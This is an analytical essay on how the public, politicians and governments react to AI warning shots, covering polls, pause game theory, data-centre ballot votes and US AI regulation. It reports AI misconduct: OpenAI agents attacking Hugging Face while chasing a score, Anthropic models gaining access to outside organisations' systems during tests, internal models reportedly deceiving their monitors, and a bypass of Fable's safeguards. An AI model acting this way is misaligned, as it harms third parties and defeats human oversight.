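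In Hobbhahn's story, people forget a lethal AI-made pathogen within a week. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, yet lawmakers were still demanding information from OpenAI seven weeks after the company admitted its role, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Attention also revived weeks after the attack when outside researchers published a 91-page report on it, according to Platformer. Hobbhahn, who now runs a company that tests AI models for deception, told Booth that the attack was "an important wake-up call".

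One of Soares's commenters had suggested that a warning shot might change AI companies even if it did not change policy. Another cited a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, an estimate that now looks much too low. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, and a source told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the attack had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about safety. But attitudes may already have been changing. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the commentator Andrew Curran said the attitudes of people he knew at the companies changed in June, when they saw what newer models could do in internal tests.

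The attack partly supports what Shah expected in 2020. He had mentioned a well-known AI that played a boat-racing game and circled to collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also pursued a score instead of doing what their makers wanted. Shah was right that powerful AI would fail for familiar reasons, but companies had known about the problem for years and still had no reliable remedy.

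Warning shots can also lead people to do the wrong thing. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress greatly increased funding for science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Americans had concluded that they needed to go faster, and they could draw the same conclusion from an AI incident if they thought China might gain control of the technology first. People may also learn too narrow a lesson. Nick Beckstead noted in 2015 that the 1918 influenza pandemic had served as a warning about later pandemics but much less about nuclear weapons.

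Krakovna was somewhat more hopeful in a later comment on her post. She thought governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which suggests that institutions improve with practice, at least against dangers similar to ones they have faced. Smaller AI disasters might give them similar practice. Alexander objects that this would not work against a superintelligence, which, unlike a virus, would understand the value of warning shots and try not to provide any.

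### Getting used to progress

Barnett's reply to Yudkowsky assumes that people will become more concerned as they see AI improve. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this assumption. It argued that early advances were easy to recognise, such as an original move by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 Go match, or the release of ChatGPT. Large improvements now arrive every few months, the essay said, but only specialists can easily tell how large they are.

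The same essay raised the concern that people fear too many different things from AI. A protest in London in early 2026 drew some people concerned about human extinction and others concerned about human creativity. Each group may be waiting for a different warning shot, whereas Sputnik heightened the one fear that most Americans shared.

Repeated alarms may have less effect each time. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February 2026 that insiders were sounding the alarm and that some had resigned, nine months before similar reports in November. Insiders do not seem to have become used to the danger so far, since far more of them spoke up in July than in February. But they work with the newest models every day, and someone who only reads the headlines may not notice much difference between one alarm and the next.

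### Models the public cannot see

People can react to visible progress only if the models they see are roughly as capable as the ones companies have. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported growing alarm inside both companies. More than two dozen sources described a rapidly widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

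Earlier in the year, the public had often learned of such models late or by chance. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that an accidental data leak in March had revealed that Anthropic was testing a model it called a "step change" in capabilities. In August the company said its staff made heavy use of a stronger "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the improvement was smaller than the previous jump.

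News of accidents also travels slowly. During tests that began in April 2026, Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The public learned of this only in late July, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had been happening internally "for a while". OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose even that attack. California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

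These delays could determine whether a law comes in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 18 months to get from AI that would alarm the public to AI that nobody can control, and that a legislature needs a year to pass a law once the public is alarmed. If the public sees the alarming AI at once, the law passes with six months to spare. If the company uses that AI internally for eight months before anyone outside finds out, the law passes two months too late.

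The delay can come from good motives. A company may withhold a dangerous model to keep criminals from misusing it, which also keeps the public from seeing evidence that might have alarmed them. The company's own staff may miss some of that evidence too. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays reports that the most advanced internal models conceal their reasoning and give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

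Still, AI development is far less secret than in Yudkowsky's basement scenario. Employees talk to reporters, and companies often announce what their unreleased models can do. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The public therefore knows that stronger models exist, even though it can't try them and has to rely on other people's accounts of the danger.

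### Whether caution pays

Someone who stayed at home in March 2020 immediately reduced their own risk of infection, whatever their neighbours did. An AI company would gain much less by stopping training. Alexander estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%. The company's researchers and computing power would probably move to competitors, and it would lose its influence over policy.

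Each country could also protect itself from the virus without relying on the others. New Zealand closed its borders and kept most of its people safe while the epidemic continued elsewhere. Raemon expected some AI companies to be as cautious as New Zealand and others to fail to be. But a cautious company cannot isolate itself from an uncontrollable AI that a rival has built.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race between AI companies carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 10% if every company pauses, but only to 19% if some pause and others continue. Each company considers losing its place in the market as bad as adding five percentage points to the risk. If a company paused alone, it would lose its place and reduce the risk by only one point, so each company keeps going. But once all the companies have paused, restarting alone would gain a company something worth five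 points and raise the risk by nine, so each has a reason to stay paused.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because everyone cooperates once they are confident the others will. A public letter can help by showing companies what their rivals would be willing to do. But if being the only company still racing were worth 12 points, each company would be tempted to restart, and the companies would need someone to enforce the pause.

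Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, thinks the main purpose of "Pacing the Frontier" was to show that the American companies might be in the easier of these situations. If so, the US government could solve their problem by regulating all of them at once. A pause agreed with China would be much harder, because each country would suspect the other of cheating. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not, Axios reported.

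Some people who think AI might kill them keep building it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was speaking in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the AI race, but he also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Companies can also resist rules that would bind all of them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits.

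Governments have, in principle, a stronger interest in safety than companies do. Martin quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who argued before the pandemic that the United States should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even if it cared only about Americans alive today. At $10 million a life, a round figure close to those US agencies use, saving 1% of 330 million people is worth $33 trillion. Unlike COVID-19, AI might also threaten governments themselves. But a government worried about losing power may fear a rival's AI more than its own companies' AI, as Bessent's remark suggests.

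### Acting late

Martin thought that late measures would have stopped a virus with an R0 below 2, but not one with an R0 of 8. Delay is only part of the reason, because a higher R0 also requires a larger cut in contacts. To stop an epidemic, people must cut their contacts by at least 1 − 1/R0, which is a third for an R0 of 1.5 and seven-eighths for an R0 of 8. A lockdown that cut contacts by 75% would bring R down from 1.5 to about 0.4, but only from 8 to 2, at which point the epidemic would still grow.

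Whether a reaction succeeds can therefore depend on facts about the danger that people do not control. For AI, the most important may be how much progress continues after a ban. A commenter on Martin's post expected a late reaction to come when AI was within a factor of 10 to 100 of the computing power needed for superintelligence. A ban on larger training runs would stop companies from closing that gap with more chips. But researchers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same results with less computing power, and a ban would give them more reason to look. The commenter therefore expected such a ban to be useful for several years at most.

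We can check this with a simple formula. Suppose a dangerous system needs G times as much computing power as the ban allows, and better algorithms reduce that need by a factor of g each year. The ban then works for ln G / ln g years. The table gives results for invented values of G and g.

| Gap when the ban begins (G) | Years gained if g = 3 | Years gained if g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
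| 100 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 22.7 |

With fast algorithmic progress, a late ban gains two to four years, which agrees with the commenter's estimate. A ban gains more than twice as much time if it either also slows research on algorithms or begins much earlier, when the gap is 10,000.

Even a two-year pause could be valuable if researchers used it to work on alignment, much as delaying infections gave time to develop vaccines. In 2023, some people argued for waiting to pause until AI was good enough to help with that research. Alexander thinks that time has roughly come. But he also expects a slowdown to take a long time to arrange, so governments that start negotiating only when they need one will be too late. Shah's point that AI allows years for decisions is less reassuring now than in 2020, because some of those years have passed.

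Governments can act very quickly against a product that is already on sale. In June 2026 US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable and Mythos, after learning of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The company eventually took both offline. The episode resembles the MNM effect, but officials could act because they knew the models existed and had heard what was wrong with them. It would be much harder for them to act against a model that only its developers knew about.

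Some mistakes may also be permanent. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, written near the end of the pandemic, predicts that people will have to live with AGI once they have built it, even if it kills millions, just as they could not eradicate COVID-19 once it had spread. The post expects a middling response and result, and advises readers to give less weight to the best and worst outcomes. A commenter asked what follows if humanity dies in the middling outcome too. If the virus had had an R0 of 8, a middling response would have led to a very bad epidemic.

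### Whether people would agree

In 2020 Wei Dai predicted that AI risk would become politicised. He also thought that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies who would help it prevent an effective response.

By late 2026 American politicians had not split over AI as neatly along party lines as Dai's prediction might suggest. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, cited warnings of existential risk when he opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. According to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced a bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" that would rapidly shut down their models. The same article notes that the coalition calling for an investigation consisted largely of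 liberal groups, and that the Republican leadership of Congress might not listen to them. The politicians IBTimes UK quoted demanding action after the November report on unreleased models were all Democrats. A party divide could still form, as it did over masks and vaccines.

The prediction about human allies has had a mild, harmless test. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users who had become attached to it protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. This required no deception, and no planning by the model.

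People also disagree about what the evidence means. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the Hugging Face attack a loss of human control. She blamed faulty reward functions in a task OpenAI had set, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training. If he is right, the attack is weak evidence about whether such training works. Hugging Face's chief executive thought the attack showed the value of making AI models openly available. Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the limited damage reassuring. Alexander compared this to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge.

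Americans disagreed bitterly about COVID-19 too, but R still stayed close to 1 because people could stay at home without persuading anyone else. Individuals cannot slow down AI in the same way, since a person who stops using a chatbot has almost no effect on what the company trains next. A slowdown depends on decisions by a few companies and governments. A political split like the one in 2020 could block those decisions, even though it left individual caution largely intact then.

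## Public attention and media scrutiny of AI

Voters can press companies and governments to slow down, but how hard they press depends on more than how worried they are. They may know about AI without thinking it dangerous, think it dangerous without ranking it above other problems, or rank it highly without voting, protesting or changing what they buy because of it. Political scientists call the priority people give an issue its salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI's dangers, argues that policymakers in democracies respond to public demand and that an issue's salience affects how much weight it gets.

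By one measure, Americans were about as worried about AI in 2026 as in 2023, even though AI had become far more capable. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of American adults call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

People express more concern when asked other questions. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast. This is compatible with Gallup's finding that 52% of respondents thought AI does as much good as harm, because someone can hold that view and still want slower progress.

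### A forecast that Gallup will test

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years. The group forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI when Gallup asked them in 2027 for the country's most important problem. It still expected AI to be unpopular. In the scenario, 25% of the public approve of the leading AI company in July 2027 and 60% disapprove.

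The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought AI Futures Project had underestimated how angry people would be about AI that could hack computers by itself. The group defended its figure in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post from spring 2025, arguing that AI's scariest abilities would stay secret and that even problems that worry many people score low on Gallup's question. Climate change had scored 1% the month before, and the group doubted that hacker AI would concern people more than four times as much. Another critic, Max Harms, thought instead that the public would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and that AI companies would be more popular than in the scenario.

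Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offers no list of answers, and people may name more than one problem. For Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 1,200 adults in July, so 1% of the sample is about 12 people and 4% is about 48.

Gallup's running table of answers, *Most Important Problem*, has no separate row for AI. The nearest category is "Advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of people mentioned in September 2026. That share had not exceeded 1% in any month since at least November 2025, as earlier results from Gallup (2026) show. The table below compares this category with three other problems during 2026, in percentages of adults.

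| Problem | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers/technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Environment/climate | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The August and September polls were the first that Gallup took entirely after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The technology figure rose by a point at most, which could be chance. Gallup's margin of error is ±4 percentage points for answers near 50%, which implies a little under one point for answers near 1%.

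So far the AI Futures Project looks right about the level, but its claim that answers to the question are hard to shift holds only for some kinds of problem. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% to 8% in two months. Mentions of economic problems rose from 16% in December 2006 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. Climate change, a slow problem whose worst effects lie mostly ahead, is a good comparison for AI that keeps improving without hurting many Americans. A war or a recession would be a better comparison if AI caused a deadly accident or a sudden wave of layoffs.

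A forecast of this figure therefore depends heavily on the chance of such an event. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster sees an 80% chance of a fairly quiet year, in which 2% name AI, and a 20% chance of a crisis, in which 15% do. The average is 4.6%, but the forecaster expects the result to be near either 2% or 15%.

Forecasters on Metaculus have mostly expected more public attention to AI than the AI Futures Project did. On Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), which covers January 2028, the estimate was 11.7% when 96 forecasters had taken part and 19.3% when 136 had. A share of 19.3% would put AI above inflation and immigration in Gallup's September table. Forecasters had an easier task with another Metaculus question, *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, which covered the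 end of 2025. They expected 1.15%, and Gallup's figure that December was 1%.

Even 4% would be a considerable reaction by the standards of this question. In September, 4% of Americans named race relations and 3% named healthcare. The AI Futures Project's figure is therefore not a prediction of near-total indifference.

Gallup's categories may also miss some concern about AI. Someone who lost their job to a chatbot might answer "jobs", and Gallup would probably count that answer under unemployment. Someone who answers "technology" may be thinking of children's phones. A rise in the technology row would be good evidence that concern about AI had grown, but a flat row is weaker evidence that it had not.

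### Rating an issue and ranking it

Pollsters find much more concern when they ask about AI by name. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in that year's congressional elections. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just below gun policy and just above the size of the federal government.

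Voters in that survey could rate any number of issues very important, and 84% gave the economy that rating. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, that asked for their two most important issues. Only 6% included AI. The shares of 44%, 6% and 1% come from different samples and months, but differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap. Voters can call AI very important without ranking it above anything else, whereas to name it unprompted they have to think of it before prices, immigration and the president.

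Many familiar issues also score much lower in Gallup's poll than in Pew's. In the Pew survey, 46% of voters called abortion very important and 45% said the same of gun policy. In Gallup's September table, abortion was at 1% and guns were below 0.5%. Few American politicians would think they can safely ignore either issue. Gallup's question is good at detecting a problem that dominates public life, but it can miss one that would lose a candidate votes.

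In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% of voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people who do not see AI's effects in their own lives. These voters may also have answered quickly, without having thought much about the question, or have meant a danger to their great-grandchildren.

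Some voters who are frightened of AI may have thought that their vote would make no difference to AI policy. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters who see no useful difference between the candidates on AI have good reason to choose based on other issues. The low priority they give AI would then partly reflect what the parties offer, and it could change quickly if one party made a clear proposal.

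Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If he is right, the low priority people give AI today is poor evidence of how they would react to a crisis. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis for people to make AI a priority. Jain thought it was too early to know the political consequences.

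Politicians also have to notice a change in priorities before they can respond to it. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation. Their guess about the public was close to The Argument's result a month later. Staff with this view had little reason to tell their employers that AI would decide many votes.

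### News coverage

Newspapers and broadcasters can make people see an issue as more important by covering it more. In experiments in the early 1980s, the political scientists Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder showed people in New Haven a series of evening newscasts with extra stories about one problem edited in. After less than a week, people who had seen stories about weak American defences ranked defence as more important than they had before.

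Coverage of AI has grown much more than it did in these experiments. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund studied 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Attention to AI increased tenfold after the release. Articles also focused more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger.

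In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz reported that *New York Times* coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic over 30 years, although fears of losing control of AI had recently become more common.

A tenfold increase in coverage did not make AI a leading problem in Gallup's polls. Forecasters on Metaculus noted that all technology issues together still scored below 0.5% after three years of rapid progress. The New Haven viewers saw extra stories about a single danger, whereas people who follow AI news also read about share prices, school essays and new products. AI also competes with other news, such as the hosepipe bans that The Spectator's columnist complained about.

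Reporters can still affect policy when few voters are paying attention. Senators demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack during a summer when at most 1% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem. A senator who reads about an accident can write to the company the same day. News coverage and outside investigation matter for this kind of response even if they never change poll results, and they matter most for models the public cannot use.

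### What people are reacting to

Job loss is the most common worry about AI that Gallup measured. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Fewer people fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from the year before.

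Optimism bias may explain part of the gap between these figures, but they don't necessarily conflict. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the country would have fewer jobs, but most workers would keep theirs.

Only 27% of adults in Gallup's survey trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Among people aged 18 to 29, that share fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The belief that AI does more harm than good also grew fastest in this age group. Young adults use AI a great deal, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain their distrust.

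Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, give people something local to object to. They use a lot of electricity, and neighbours may blame them for higher bills, noise and the loss of farmland. In Pew Research Center's October survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them. Even among people backing Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. Energy policy was very important to 54% of voters, and AI to 44%.

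A 2026 poll in countries including Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and the United States found that losing control of AI was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse. Many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, according to GZERO Media (2026).

But most of the few Americans who treat AI as a priority do not seem to do so because of this fear. According to The Argument's figures, 27% of voters think extinction likely, and 25% think so without making AI a top issue, which leaves about 2% who think extinction likely and make AI a top issue. Since 6% of voters make AI a top issue, around two-thirds of that group do not consider extinction likely. The figures are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from somewhat under half to well above two-thirds.

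### The votes on data centres

In November 2026 American voters approved 40 of 41 proposed restrictions on data centres, the clearest case so far of large numbers of people acting against the AI industry. In a Gallup poll shortly before the votes, 1% named technology as the main national problem. Ballot measures let people act on an issue even if it is not their priority, because they can block a data centre without giving up anything else. In an election for Congress, they must weigh their dislike of data centres against the economy, healthcare and everything else.

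The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cautioned that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. That is about half the results, so one well-organised campaign or local grievance could have affected many of them. The places that voted were also not a random sample, because restrictions are more likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. A town that had never discussed data centres might have voted differently. Pew's survey does not have this weakness and suggests that the dislike is widespread, but it does not measure how many people would turn out to vote on the issue.

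The results also do not show what voters feared, because people worried about human extinction from AI and people worried about higher electricity bills would both have voted yes.

### Whether this attention makes a catastrophe less likely

The voters' motives matter because different complaints have different remedies. If people mainly object to their electricity bills, a company can satisfy them by building its own power station or paying more for electricity, and still train the same model. If they object to the data center itself, the company can build it in another state or country.

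Restrictions might still slow AI down by making computing power scarcer. In its 2025 post, the AI Futures Project put the growth in computing power used for the largest AI systems at about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, and restrictions left companies with 10% less computing power than they would otherwise have had, they would reach any given level later by

ln(1/0.9) / ln 4 ≈ 0.08 years,

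or about four weeks. Restrictions that halved their computing power would delay them by six months. Local votes would have to spread a long way, and companies would have to run out of other sites, before the direct effect on a catastrophe became large.

Worry about jobs leads to other remedies. In a poll by The Argument, voters said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI did the damage that people fear. Either might prevent a great deal of hardship, but neither would make an AI system safer. Voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing. A ban on automating software engineering could matter much more for catastrophic risk than a jobs guarantee or basic income if it also applied inside AI companies, which use AI to write the code for its successors. People who support a ban to protect programmers'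 jobs probably do not have that effect in mind.

Distrust of AI companies is more useful for safety. People who don't believe a company's assurances have a reason to want outside audits, public reports of accidents and legal liability for harm. These measures could help reveal a dangerous model even if their supporters have never thought about loss of control.

If the public gave AI higher priority, that would also change who has influence over policy. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business managers usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore, because they know the subject and keep lobbying after others lose interest. They lose much of this advantage when an issue becomes prominent. AI safety rules are highly technical, so by this argument companies will find them easier to weaken while the public is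 focused on prices and immigration.

Prominence also has a drawback, because parties tend to take opposite sides on prominent issues. In Pew's October survey, 54% of people backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, against 34% of those backing Republicans. The gap was far wider on the environment and climate policy, at 66% against 15%. If AI followed the same course, more people would rank it highly, but a party that took power might repeal whatever the other had passed. Half of adults agree with neither party on AI, which suggests that the issue has not yet followed that course.

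Public pressure also has to come early enough to affect policy. The next congressional elections are in November 2028, so even a sharp rise in Gallup's figure during 2027 would at first influence politicians only by making them fear losing later. That fear may be enough to make them take steps that carry little political risk, such as holding a hearing. It is less likely to make them pass a law that powerful companies oppose if most of the public would be satisfied with lower electricity bills.

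## How governments have responded to AI progress

In November 2023 Barnett made a forecast specific enough to check, giving a 60–90% chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful AI models before 2035. He expected safety rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved and more people feared losing control of it.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expected a more sudden change. He predicted that the US government would start to take AGI seriously as it approached and would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He compared this with March 2020, when American authorities that had done little about COVID-19 shut down much of the country within weeks. His forecast resembles Martin's MNM effect, except that the government takes over the dangerous work instead of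 stopping it.

### A federal order and its repeal

President Biden signed the first major federal rules on powerful AI in October 2023, 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model and to share the results of their safety tests. It defined the models it covered partly by what they might be able to do, such as escape human control through deception, but it did not require companies to test for that ability.

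President Biden issued his October 2023 executive order on AI in response to visible progress, since AI had so far done little harm. Barnett took the order as a clear sign that society would deal seriously with AI risk. But President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, in January 2025. In *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, the law firm Linklaters took the revocation as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. AI had not become safer in the meantime, but voters had elected a new president, and presidents can revoke their predecessors' executive orders.

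### The states and Congress

State legislatures passed laws that a president cannot simply revoke. California adopted one in September 2025, and New York followed in December. California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. They must also report when a model deceives them to evade their controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

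These laws were also a response to AI progress, and lobbying helped shape them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that much of the industry had opposed, and the state's 2025 law relies more on disclosure. In 2026 Illinois legislators went further, passing a bill under which auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

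Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) recounts. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even the ban's leading supporter voted to drop it after a compromise collapsed. In December, Trump signed an order threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous". AI companies had lobbied for relief from having different rules in each state, which both the ban and the order offered. Neither measure followed an accident or a particular new model.

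The main federal safety bill has stalled over the same issue. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make the largest AI companies hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. A Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would make companies follow the auditors' advice. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws about the development of AI models. Many safety groups opposed the draft. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections.

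By November 2026, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build more capable AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### The order of June 2026

Trump had spent more than a year removing restrictions on AI when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first gave it only to selected partners, to repair their own systems. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* links this ability to the concerns behind the order, which Trump signed on 2 June.

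Lobbying delayed Trump's AI executive order by less than two weeks. In late May, after the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former AI czar David Sacks spent a night pressing Trump to drop the order. Trump cancelled the ceremony and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he later signed was very similar to the original, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Transformer credits three senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with reviving it.

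The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provides for a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A covered model's developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Those partners may get the model weeks or months before the public does, although news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release.

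Companies do not have to take part, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing system. The test covers only cyberattacks, so a model could pass it and still be deceptive. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted in Transformer, thought the 30 days were a reasonable compromise but was more concerned about models that companies use internally. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the US government knew of it.

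### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, the government acted much more forcefully. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, when it received a government directive about both models at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The directive did not order Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, though the first reports could easily be misread that way.

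According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two Anthropic models, including Fable 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Its other models stayed available. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes the directive as an export control that the Commerce Department imposed in a private letter.

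The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Jassy's concerns were reportedly about powerful models in general, not Anthropic in particular.

The seriousness of the flaw is still in dispute. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and it found that other companies' public models could find them without the technique. The Commerce Department gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic argued that almost no company could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to all of them.

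On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable. Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks, and to work with the government on standards for future models.

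The administration probably acted mainly out of concern about the models' abilities. It also asked OpenAI, which had no similar quarrel with the Pentagon, to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. But the administration may also have used a small flaw to punish Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a failed contract negotiation, and Anthropic was suing over the label.

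The episode shows that official documents can be an unreliable basis for forecasting policy. On 2 June Trump signed an order ruling out compulsory approval of new models, but by the end of the month his Commerce Secretary announced that he had approved one. The directive also fits Barnett's 2023 worry that governments would act hastily on limited evidence.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 brought a milder federal response. On 29 September, roughly ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page agreement as Washington's answer to a run of safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no legal duties.

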